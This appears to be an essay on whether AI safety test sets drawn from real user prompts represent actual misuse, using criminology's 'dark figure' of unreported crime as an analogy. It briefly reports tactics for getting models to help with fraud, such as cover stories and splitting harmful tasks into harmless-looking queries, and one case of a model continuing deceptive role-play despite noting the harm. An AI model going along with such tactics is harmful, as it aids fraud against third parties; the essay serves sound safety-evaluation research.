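# Do safety test sets drawn from observed user prompts represent actual misuse?

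## How criminologists count crime that is not reported

A safety test set is a fixed collection of prompts that researchers give an AI model to score its responses, most often on whether it helps with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Some test sets consist of prompts that real people typed. Suppose a university group offers free use of a chatbot to anyone who agrees to the publication of their conversations. Over a year, the group gathers a million conversations and makes a test set from the two thousand requests that look most harmful. The collection doesn't include requests from a romance scammer who needs several hundred affectionate messages in good English, because he would never agree to publish them and can pay for an account elsewhere or run a model on his own computer. If a new model refuses 99% of the two thousand prompts, researchers may still know little about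 how it would respond to him.

Test prompts come from three sources. Experts or contractors write some by hand, usually from a list of harms. Language models generate others when researchers want many variations quickly. The rest are observed prompts, which real users typed. Researchers find these in published chat datasets, in a provider's own logs, and on forums where people trade jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model give a response it was trained to refuse. Observed prompts are attractive because nobody had to imagine them, but how a prompt was found affects what kind of prompt it is likely to be.

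In this field, "misuse" can mean using an AI system to cause or prepare harm, or using it in breach of the provider's rules. The scammer does both, while a teenager who coaxes a chatbot into obscene jokes probably only breaks the rules. Harmful misuse is harder to count than rule-breaking. Criminologists have worked on a similar problem for almost two hundred years, because they want to know about all offences but can only see the ones that somebody noticed and wrote down.

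### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that occur but do not appear in a given record. Which offences it includes depends on the record. If a woman tells a survey interviewer about an assault she never reported to the police, the assault is part of the police statistics' dark figure but not the survey's.

The idea goes back to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician who studied French court statistics around 1830. Quetelet knew that the courts saw only some of the crimes that people committed. He got round this with an assumption. Write N for the offences committed in a year, R for the offences in the record, and r = R/N for the share that reaches the record. Between year 1 and year 2 the record then changes by

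R₂/R₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (r₂/r₁).

Quetelet assumed that r stays about the same from year to year. The last factor is then 1, so if recorded crime has risen by a fifth, total crime has also risen by a fifth, whether 10% or 60% of crimes reach the courts. He said r depends on how serious the offence is, how active the authorities are, how carefully offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims know that someone has wronged them. He claimed that r would hold steady as long as those causes did.

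That condition carries a lot of weight, and later writers doubted it. By the end of the nineteenth century, according to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, numerous critics were calling judicial and prison statistics incomplete because of undetected, unreported and unrecorded crime. In 1931 the American criminologist Thorsten Sellin turned the complaint into a working rule. A count loses value as an index of crime with each procedural step that separates it from the offence. The police hear of an offence, arrest someone for it, a prosecutor brings a charge, a court convicts, a prison admits. Each step drops cases for reasons of its own, such as a missing witness or a plea bargain, and those reasons have little to do with how much crime there is. Anyone who wants to follow the level of burglary should therefore count burglaries known to the police and leave the number of imprisoned burglars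 alone. (The later steps do have a use. A conviction is much better evidence that a particular crime took place than a phone call is. Sellin's rule concerns totals and trends.)

In 1963, John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel went further by separating the processes that produce behaviour from the processes that produce a rate. If a youth breaks a window, for example, whether the act enters the delinquency rate depends on whether a patrol officer takes the youth home or to the station, and on which box a clerk ticks. On their view, official statistics measure these decisions, so the figures are good data about police forces and courts but poor data about offenders. Shulman, in a paper to the International Congress of Criminology in 1965, similarly described police statistics as a product of the police's limited role in controlling crime, and urged his colleagues to measure more widely.

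*On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) divided the field into "realists" and "institutionalists". Realists wanted data that covered as much of the real crime as possible. Institutionalists held that crime has a valid meaning only through a society's organised, legitimate responses to it, so a crime that no institution has dealt with is not simply missing from the data. Victim surveys had just arrived, and realists hoped they would reveal the dark figure of unreported crime. Biderman and Reiss were more cautious, because a survey also processes what people say through its definitions and coding rules, and so produces another set of events that an institution has defined and captured. They concluded that what a new method selects matters more than how much extra crime it reveals.

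This conclusion applies almost unchanged to AI test sets. The number of observed prompts in a set matters less than which kinds of misuse were more likely to be included.

### Three ways of counting

Criminologists have three main instruments: police records, victimisation surveys and self-report surveys.

An offence enters police records when someone brings it to the attention of the police and an officer records it as a crime. Both steps can introduce bias. Reporting bias arises when some events are more likely than others to come to the record-keeper's notice. Recording bias arises when the record-keeper looks for, classifies or keeps some events more than others. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the crime figures for England and Wales, still prefers police records for homicide, robbery and offences with weapons. Robbery and weapons offences are too rare for a household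 survey to measure well, and homicide leaves no victim to interview. For general trends, the Office warns that police records are better indicators of police activity than of crime, which is close to what Kitsuse and Cicourel said.

In a victimisation survey, interviewers ask a sample of people which offences they have suffered, whether or not the police know about them. The US National Crime Victimization Survey dates from the early 1970s and in a typical year covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in about 150,000 households (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). Such surveys don't depend on police records, but they have other gaps. The equivalent survey for England and Wales leaves out businesses, tourists, and people who live in care homes, prisons or student halls. Statisticians call this coverage error, and a larger sample would not fix it because these groups have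 no chance of being selected. The survey also misses offences without a specific victim, such as drug possession.

Surveys also miss information because some people in the sample do not answer, or do not answer fully. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that 53% of eligible American households took part in 2025, and 78% of eligible people within those households, which gives an overall response rate of about 41%. Weighting can correct for some of this, but only to the extent that the people who refuse resemble the people who agree. Victims also hold things back from interviewers. The Office for National Statistics accepts that its face-to-face questions underestimate domestic violence, and it takes its preferred estimate from a section that respondents fill in privately.

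Self-report surveys ask people which offences they have committed. They can detect drug use and other offences that no victim would mention. Their results have also contradicted some firm beliefs. In the 1950s James Short and Ivan Nye gave anonymous questionnaires to American high-school students and found little connection between delinquency and parents' social class, although the inmates of reformatories came disproportionately from poor families. The method is less reliable for serious crime. Respondents may lie, boast or forget, and a sample of a few thousand schoolchildren will include many shoplifters but hardly any armed robbers. The most active offenders are also the least likely to be in class when the survey is given.

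### Official figures from two countries

In 2024, the latest year for which the American survey has figures on reporting, the police learned of about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. The preliminary estimates for 2025 include no reporting figures, and the final report is due in 2027. According to Tapp and Coen, victims' reasons for not reporting include fear of reprisal, the belief that the police could not or would not do anything, and the view that the matter was private or too trivial.

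The averages hide a wide spread between offences.

| Offence (United States, 2024) | Estimated victimisations | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 75% |
| Robbery | 642,150 | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,609,650 | 41% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 40% |
| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 24% |

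An uneven rate of this sort changes the apparent mix of crime as well as the total. If offences of type k make up a share π_k of all offences, and a fraction r_k of them reaches the record, then their share of the record is

π_k r_k / Σ_j π_j r_j,

where the sum runs over all types. Vehicle theft made up about 7% of the thefts that American households suffered in 2024 (vehicle theft and "other theft" together). Apply the reporting rates, and it makes up about 19% of the thefts that the police heard of. Presumably insurance has much to do with this, since insurers want a police report for a stolen car and few people claim for a stolen bicycle pump. Anyone who drew a "representative" sample of thefts from police reports would overstate car theft by a factor of about two and a half, and a bigger sample would reproduce the same error with more precision.

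The figures are also hard to reconcile with Quetelet's constant ratio. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated number of rapes and sexual assaults rose from 481,000 to 561,000, a change within sampling error. The share reported to the police fell from 46% to 24%, so the number of reports fell by about 40% even though the estimated number of offences did not fall. Over the same year, the reported share of robberies rose from 42% to 73%. Both changes in the reported share are statistically significant by the usual test. But victims probably did not change their habits that much in a year, and some of the movement is probably noise, because the 2024 figures rest on half the usual sample.

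The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, split its 2024 sample at random and interviewed one half with the old questions and the other half with redesigned ones, which is close to an experiment on the questionnaire. The old questions gave 23.3 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, and the new ones gave 28.7, according to Truman and Tapp. For property crime, the rates per 1,000 households were 97.6 and 138.0. Only the new total includes vandalism, but without it the new rate is still about 127.6, or 31% above the old one. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, noticed that the gap was generally wider for offences that victims tend not to report. Sexual assault and robbery fit this pattern: the rate for sexual assault was 2.0 per 1,000 with the old questions and 3.2 with the new, while the rate for robbery was 2.2 with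 both. Vehicle theft does not fit, because its rate was 6.3 with the old questions and 8.9 with the new although three-quarters of victims call the police. The old questions therefore missed a sizeable amount of crime, even though criminologists use the survey to measure the dark figure of police statistics. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, advise readers to consider police data and the survey together when judging whether crime has changed.

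The best evidence on recording bias is British. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police in England and Wales, checked whether the 43 police forces had recorded a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to them. The forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes, and HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that this amounts to more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The share unrecorded was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Officers could also cancel a crime record if later information proved that no crime had taken place. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 cancelled records of rape.

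The inspectors blamed the under-recording mostly on weak supervision and officers who did not know the rules. They also looked for dishonest manipulation and found relatively little hard evidence of it, although several forces admitted that performance targets had distorted recording in the past. Recorded crimes were classified correctly 96% of the time, so the loss came almost entirely from crimes that officers did not record at all, which cannot be seen in the finished statistics.

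Police forces then improved their recording, which made their statistics a worse guide to trends. According to the Office for National Statistics, police-recorded violence has risen greatly since 2015, mainly because of better recording. Its survey estimates 939,000 incidents of violence in the year to June 2026, 36% fewer than a decade earlier. Better recording still distorts trends on a smaller scale. In the year to June 2026, recorded robberies rose by 10% overall, mainly because the police had become better at recording robberies of businesses, while recorded robberies of personal property fell by 7%.

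The largest jump in the English and Welsh figures came from new questions. Until the middle of the 2010s, the survey did not ask about fraud or computer misuse, such as viruses and the hacking of personal data. For the year to March 2016, the Office for National Statistics estimated 6.3 million incidents on the old basis, down from 6.8 million the year before. It separately published its first estimates for the new categories, 3.8 million frauds and 2.0 million computer misuse offences. With the first full year of answers, to September 2016, it estimated 6.2 million incidents on the old basis, 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million computer misuse offences. Together these came to 11.8 million, nearly double the total on the old basis. In *Did crime rates just double overnight?* (2016), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact explained that the survey now covered more kinds of crime, and that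 the kinds it had always covered were still declining.

In the year to June 2026 the total was 9.7 million incidents, and more than half of them were fraud (4.5 million) or computer misuse (817,000). For years, a careful national survey with a random sample had therefore missed about half of what it now counts as crime against individuals and households, because nobody had included questions about those offences. Nobody could have found the gap from the old figures alone, since they would look the same whether a category had been left out or had no incidents.

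### From an act of misuse to a test set

Sellin's procedural steps have a counterpart for AI. Someone uses a chatbot to prepare a fraud. For this act to end up in a test set, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Somebody is in a position to see it. This may be the provider, who holds the conversation in its logs, or a researcher with whom the user has agreed to share it.
2. Something flags it, most often a classifier, which is a program that labels text as belonging to a category such as harmful or harmless.
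3. A person, or a more capable model, reviews the flagged conversation and agrees that it is misuse. The provider may then ban the account.
4. Somebody publishes the prompt or puts it in a test set.

The losses multiply, as they do with crime. If the police hear of 48% of violent offences and record 67% of those, police records include 32% of violent offences. These percentages come from different countries and years, so the product is only an illustration. A prompt's chance of reaching a test set is the product of four such fractions, and each can differ by type of misuse. As an invented example, suppose people commit 1,000 acts of each of two types of misuse.

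| Stage | Blunt requests for bomb instructions | Scam messages that pass as ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visible to someone who could keep a record | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged | 400 | 20 |
| Confirmed on review | 200 | 10 |
| In the test set | 20 | 1 |

Equal numbers of bomb and scam acts have produced a test set with 20 bomb prompts and one scam prompt. Differences in visibility account for a factor of 2, and differences in flagging for a factor of 10. Review and publication removed most of the remaining items, but in the same proportion for both kinds, so the mix did not change. Somebody who knew the visibility and flagging rates for each kind of misuse could correct the mix by giving each scam prompt 20 times the weight of a bomb prompt, but a single prompt is weak evidence for any conclusion about scams. If the classifier had missed every scam message,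 there would be nothing to weight, just as the English and Welsh survey had no fraud data to weight before it asked about fraud.

The order of the steps can vary. In a published dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots, users agree to publication before anyone searches for harmful prompts. The romance scammer is therefore excluded at the agreement step, before any classifier runs.

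By Sellin's rule, a test set is a poor measure of the amount of misuse because, like prison statistics for crime, it is produced many steps after the act itself. It can still be useful for other purposes, just as a study of prisoners can teach a good deal about burglars. The problem arises when someone assumes that the mix of prompts in a test set matches the mix of misuse in the world.

### Where the comparison with crime strains

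Many misuses of AI have no victim who knows of them. Victimisation surveys work because a householder knows about the burglary. The target of a romance scam may eventually learn that the lover was a fraud, but cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the letters. If someone asks a model how to culture a pathogen and gets no further, there is no victim at all. Criminologists have the same problem with drug offences, and Quetelet listed victims' ignorance among the reasons crimes go unrecorded. Such offences are a minor gap in ordinary crime surveys, but they may make up a large part of AI misuse, so surveys of AI misuse have to be designed to account for them.

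A prompt also comes before any harm it might lead to. Crime statisticians have had to decide where an offence begins. The American survey counts threats and attempted violence along with completed violence, and it separates burglary from trespassing by whether the intruder stole or tried to steal something. Statisticians can make these distinctions because respondents describe what happened, but a prompt often doesn't include that information. A request for a convincing bank letter could come from a thief, a company that trains its staff to spot fraud, or a novelist. A count of harmful-looking prompts will therefore include many written out of curiosity or for testing, and it will miss innocent-looking requests that serve a crime. Breaches of the provider's rules are easier to identify from the text, which is one reason to keep the two senses of misuse separate.

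In policing, some people report crimes and others record them. This division made the 2014 inspection possible, because inspectors could start with a report from a member of the public and look for the matching crime record. With a chatbot, usually nobody makes a report. The provider's own systems hold the conversation, its staff write the rules and set the classifier's threshold, and its managers decide what to release. Reporting bias and recording bias both arise within one company, which has a commercial interest in how the result looks. Kitsuse and Cicourel's argument applies more strongly here than it did to the police. If a provider flags twice as many accounts this quarter as last, the cause may be more misuse or a new classifier, and an outsider without access to the logs has little means of telling which.

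Those logs are the only thing that makes AI misuse easier to study than crime. No police force has a recording of everything that happened in its district, but a provider often has something like that for its own service, including conversations nobody flagged, for as long as it keeps them. Any misuse on the service is therefore in the data, though unlabeled, and the provider could estimate its extent by having people read a random sample of conversations, without needing a victim or witness to come forward. Privacy promises and short retention periods limit this method, and it can't detect misuse outside the service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer seeing the use, so a scammer who writes his letters with such a model on his own computer leaves no log with any provider.

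## What a misuse test set is supposed to represent

Even a provider that could keep and read every conversation would have to decide what to count before building a representative test set. A sample represents a particular population, and "misuse of chatbots" is too vague to specify one. The phrase could cover one product in one month or every model that anyone runs, and misuse could be counted in messages, people or money lost.

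The word "representative" is also ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found that it can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or merely inclusive. Anders Kiaer, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted a sample to be a miniature of the whole, but no sample can match its population in every respect. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the method of drawing a sample rather than to the sample itself. Under his definition, a sample can be far out of proportion to the population, as long as the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

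### What to count

Suppose a gang runs a romance scam through twenty chatbot accounts. Its members send 6,000 messages in 600 conversations in a month, and nearly all of them ask for a translation or a warmer way to say good morning. Only 12 would look like part of a fraud to someone who didn't know about the scam. The victims lose $200,000. In the same month, 2,000 unconnected users each send one crude sexual request, which breaks the provider's rules but harms nobody.

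| Unit | Fraud | Crude sexual requests | Fraud's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns (a lone user counts as one) | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Messages that look harmful by themselves | 12 | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Accounts | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Conversations | 600 | 2,000 | 23% |
| All messages | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% |
| Money lost | $200,000 | $0 | 100% |

A test set drawn from messages that a classifier flagged would follow the count of harmful-looking messages, and would contain almost no fraud.

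Real operations can be much larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's reasoning touched on the harm, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic says its published cases are notable rather than typical misuse, so this one doesn't show how common such operations are, but it does show that a reviewer could read many messages from a fraud without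 recognising the fraud.

A single operation can also combine several kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network of ChatGPT accounts that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes, and sometimes used a dating persona to sell a fake investment. Some of its users also used ChatGPT to translate messages between staff and keep records of employees' debts and fines. These office tasks helped keep the fraud going, but few people would think to include them in a test set.

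A model's failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 2% of harmful messages, and someone rewords a refused request up to 50 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting help at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that people with a difficult harmful task often split it into queries that each look harmless.

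*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that are closer to a whole fraud campaign. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, chose romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives partly because these frauds are common. Each test has twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, research on the target, forgery, contact, evasion and scaling up. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users, and had police and policy specialists check the scenarios, so the realism depends on what those specialists know.

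### The same words from different people

A nurse worried about a dosing error, a novelist working on a plot and a poisoner each ask a chatbot how much of a common heart medicine would kill an adult, and how soon anyone would notice. If misuse means causing or preparing harm, only the poisoner has misused the model, but all three typed the same sentence, and a test set contains only that sentence. If 1,000 people send it and two are poisoners, a classifier will count either 1,000 attempts at misuse or none, depending on whether it flags the wording.

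More context is of limited help, because the poisoner can claim to be a nurse and anyone can claim, like the novelist, to be writing fiction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, says that the model usually cannot verify such claims. It asks the model to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or careful and the answer is easy to find, so the model should probably say what not to mix. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million would do harm with the answer, while others are acceptable even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible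 harm is small or the benefit to other users is large.

This is a sensible way to decide how to answer, but it makes a test set harder to interpret. The label "a model should refuse this" depends on both a guess about who asks and a judgement about how bad the worst outcome would be. A prompt can deserve the label when almost nobody who sends it is malicious, so the number of prompts with the label is not the number of misuse attempts, even if every label is right.

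Prompts with obvious intent are also an atypical sample of misuse. Discussing biological research, Anthropic says that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, since more capable ones keep their requests plausible. Mai and colleagues asked for the same information in two ways, once with a stated criminal purpose and once with a cover story such as preparing a security presentation. Across 14 models, requests with the cover story got more help. Most responses were of little practical use either way, with 88.5% scoring in the bottom two of six grades for material that a fraudster could use directly. Still, a failure rate measured on openly malicious requests probably underestimates the rate for disguised ones, and the people who disguise their requests are presumably the more serious offenders.

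### Three populations and a formula

A test set could stand for any of at least three populations.

All traffic is every message users send to a product in some period. The failure rate on a random sample of this traffic estimates how often the deployed model gives a harmful response. Nearly all of the sample would be homework, recipes and code, and several thousand messages might include no serious misuse.

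A test set could represent a narrower population, all misuse attempts, with each attempt equally likely to be selected. The failure rate then estimates the share of attempts that succeed, but an obscene joke counts as much as a fraud.

In misuse weighted by harm, an attempt's chance of selection is proportional to the damage it would do if the model complied. This is the population to aim for if the purpose of the test is to reduce harm. Expected harm per attempt is

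H = Σ_k s_k f_k h_k,

where s_k is the share of attempts that are of kind k, f_k is the model's failure rate on that kind, and h_k is the harm that one failure does. Now build a test set in which kind k has the share

w_k = s_k h_k / Σ_j s_j h_j.

A model's failure rate on this set, Σ_k w_k f_k, equals H divided by Σ_j s_j h_j. The divisor is the same for all models that face the same attempts, so ranking them by failure rate also ranks them by expected harm.

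h_k should include only the harm that the model adds. A scammer gains little from a chatbot if a search engine would have given him the same information. Mai and colleagues therefore graded the information in responses against a stand-in for web search, and found that in 67.5% of responses the models either refused or added nothing to what the stand-in provided.

The mix of request types in a test set can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose models X and Y receive only crude sexual requests and fraud requests, and both types are equally harmful.

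| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on crude sexual requests | 2% | 6% |
| Failure rate on fraud requests | 10% | 4% |
| Score on a test set that is 90% sexual, 10% fraud | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Score if real misuse is 30% sexual, 70% fraud | 7.6% | 4.6% |

On the test set, X fails half as often as Y, but in real use it fails considerably more often than Y. The two models fail equally often when fraud makes up 40% of attempts. Even with the test set's 90–10 mix, Y is the better model if a fraud failure does more than six times the harm of a sexual one.

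Something similar happens with measured refusal rates. For four categories (self-harm, hate, sexual content, and violence or extremism), Yu and colleagues multiplied each model's rate of failing to refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real interactions with a chatbot. They write that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category, but the ranking can change when the categories are added up. For example, on a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus fails less often than the smaller Llama 3 model (both from 2024), 14.9% against 17.1%. Weighted by prevalence, however, Opus produces about 200 failures per 10,000 messages and Llama about 137, because Opus did worse on sexual content, by far the most common of the four categories.

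That doesn't make Llama the safer model. If a failure on sexual content does less than about a fifteenth as much harm as a failure in the other categories, Opus ranks as safer again. Fraud isn't among the four categories, and the prevalence figures also miss whatever WildChat left out, a sampling bias that Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

Harm per failure is the hardest term to estimate. Yu and colleagues tried it for copyright, where courts put a price on the damage. They started from a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo, then allowed for how often people send jailbreak prompts, how few infringements reach court, and the size of a typical award, about $31,600. They estimated that a platform with 1,000 daily users would face an expected liability of around $10,000 a year. They had no figure for the share of jailbreak prompts that concern copyright, so they used the share of messages that match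 any well-known jailbreak pattern, about 1%. Awards also vary widely, from roughly $345 to $2.9 million within two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is a rough illustration, and harm is easier to estimate for copyright than for a suicide or a stolen pension. Perhaps for this reason, only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades.

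### The case for stress tests

Defenders of unrepresentative test sets reasonably argue that developers should test for extremely harmful requests, however rare they are. Car makers similarly crash cars into barriers, although very few journeys end that way. Suppose one misuse attempt in a million seeks help with a pathogen, and a failure there would do a billion times the harm of an average failure elsewhere. At equal failure rates, such requests would contribute about a thousand times as much to expected harm as all the others together, but a random sample of 2,000 attempts would almost certainly include none of them.

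The shares also change. If fraudsters learn that model X helps them and model Y doesn't, they will move to X, and fraud will make up more of X's misuse than earlier measurements showed. A test weighted by last year's attempts can miss a weakness that attackers have yet to find.

This reply seems right for severe and rare misuse, and the formula gives the same answer. But a stress test supports only some of the claims people base on it. A failure proves that the model can fail on that request, whoever sent it. Running two versions of a model on the same prompts can show whether a repair worked on those prompts. A long run of refusals is some evidence that the model resists the methods the testers tried.

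A stress test can't show how often a deployed model does harm or which kinds of misuse are common. A pooled score also can't show which of two models is safer overall. If five of 1,000 prompts are about pathogens, a model that fails only those five scores 99.5%, so testers need to report results for each kind of misuse separately.

The reply is also an awkward defence of observed prompts in particular, because if the aim is to cover rare and terrible requests, experts can write them whether or not any user ever typed one. Observed prompts contribute phrasing and tricks that experts wouldn't have thought of. But people usually choose them to say something about real use, which requires a population for the prompts to represent. Neyman's approach allows for both purposes. Testers can oversample the severe kinds of request, record by how much, and weight the results to correct for it.

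### How existing test sets choose their prompts

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Very few contained naturalistic conversations between users and models. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were generated entirely by language models. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the datasets "largely fail to reflect real-world LLM usage". They also asked dataset creators to say which users a test is meant to cover, for example malicious or vulnerable ones, which amounts to asking them to name a population.

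These figures describe public datasets. The same review looked at 29 releases of leading models and found published safety results for 16. Developers used their own undisclosed data for 11 of those 16, so outsiders could not check how natural the prompts were.

Later reviews give little sign that sampling has become more careful. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, published up to 2024. The makers of 12.3% of them had used whatever data was easy to get, and the makers of another 27.0% had partly done so. Only 17.1% involved any random sampling. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define the full range of possible tasks and then take a random or stratified sample from it. Making a test bigger or more stable doesn't replace this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every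 time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure.

Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks tested only for predefined kinds of risk. They recommend drawing test prompts from large collections of real conversations. Röttger and colleagues had already suggested two such collections, WildChat and LMSYS.

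## How public collections of prompts are formed and what they leave out

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Röttger and colleagues suggested, each contain about a million conversations. Researchers also use ShareGPT and ShareChat, which contain conversations that users published themselves, and jailbreak prompts that people post on Reddit, Discord and specialised websites. None of these is a sample from a list of chatbot users. People contributed to them because they wanted an audience, a free model or a way to compare several models, and those motives affected what they typed. The people who released the data then removed some of it.

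### Conversations that users shared

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations using a browser extension. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, report that the site encouraged users to share their "wildest" conversations. Outsiders copied the posted conversations through the site's API before it shut down. One copy, *ShareGPT90K*, holds about 90,000 of them.

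People post what they think others will enjoy or find useful, and someone preparing a fraud has no reason to publish the evidence. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) compared samples of 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT and from WildChat, and found that explanations, information retrieval and computer code were much more common in the ShareGPT sample. They think this is probably because users chose which conversations to share.

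*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects chatbot conversations that users shared through public links. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for these links, then used a script to open each page and copy the text. They gathered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of them and Claude for less than 1%. Yan and colleagues cannot tell how much of this imbalance comes from what people share and how much from what the archive happened to save.

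A conversation therefore got into ShareChat only if the user created a link and the link appeared somewhere the archive would find it. The archive would usually miss a link sent in a private message. Before release, Yan and colleagues also removed names, phone numbers and other personal details.

Yan and colleagues defend this method by arguing that users typed without an audience in mind, because they decided to share after the conversation was over. That is probably true of most users, but someone who plans to post a funny exchange has an audience in mind from the first message. Yan and colleagues accept that the method has its own bias, because people share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

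A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, as of September 2026. It keeps toxic output, which its maintainers say other collections often remove. Anyone who downloads it must agree to delete any conversation the maintainers later report as removed, so people who regret sharing a conversation can still keep it out of later studies.

In the summer of 2025, many shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations turned up in search engines. Some of the people who wrote them had apparently meant the link only for a friend. These conversations give a narrow view of users who did not mean to be public, because every one of those users had still created a link, and a romance scammer has no reason to create one. ShareChat comes closest to measuring how such users behave, since it covers the same platforms and months and includes conversations whether or not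 the user wanted a wide audience. But it does not record whether a link was meant for one friend or for everyone, so it can't show whether the two groups behave differently.

### Visitors to a comparison site

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a website where visitors could talk to 25 models for free. The researchers ran the site and collected the conversations between April and August 2023, from about 210,000 internet addresses. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or let the site pick two without naming them. They did not have to register, but they accepted terms of use that allowed the researchers to publish what they typed.

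A site like this attracts people who are curious about the models. Programming was the most common topic, but some visitors came to test the models. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in batches. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) often found a stock request in the 777,453 English conversations for the model to say something toxic in the role of some social group. Someone who types that is presumably checking whether the model will do it, since a person who wants to torment a neighbour would ask for something about the neighbour.

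The users also differed from model to model. According to figures from Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged a user's message in about 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the default model, about 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B, and 5% of those with GPT-4.

Such gaps could arise because some models provoke users or because some attract rougher users. To separate these explanations, Zeng and colleagues looked at each visitor's first message, which is sent before the model has responded. Across 24 models, the classifier flagged between 0.2% and 7.0% of first messages for harassment or hate, compared with 0.3% to 2.3% of later messages. Most of the difference therefore comes from who used each model or what they had heard about it. The lowest figure is based on only six messages, and repeated prompts widen the gap, but without the repeats the highest rate is still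 about 15 times the lowest. The released data do not identify which conversations came from blind comparisons, where visitors could not have chosen the model.

The amount of misuse in LMSYS-Chat-1M depends partly on which models the site offered while it was collecting the data. Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to deployed products in general.

Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations for others to study. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information, and many of the remaining ones have placeholders instead of names. This filtering protects people's privacy, but it probably excludes some kinds of misuse more than others, because an identity thief or a stalker is more likely than most users to paste in somebody's address.

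Makers of test sets then narrow the collection further. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set for testing moderation tools, began as a random sample of one month's conversations with the Vicuna model. It excludes non-English and "noisy" content and covers only the first exchange of each conversation. Zheng and colleagues built a small safety benchmark from the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models. They defined an attempt as a conversation in which the classifier flagged something the user wrote, so a polite request for help with a fraud had little chance of being among the 50.

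### Free access in exchange for consent

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering free use of OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, and users needed no account. The released data include each user's country and a scrambled code in place of their internet address.

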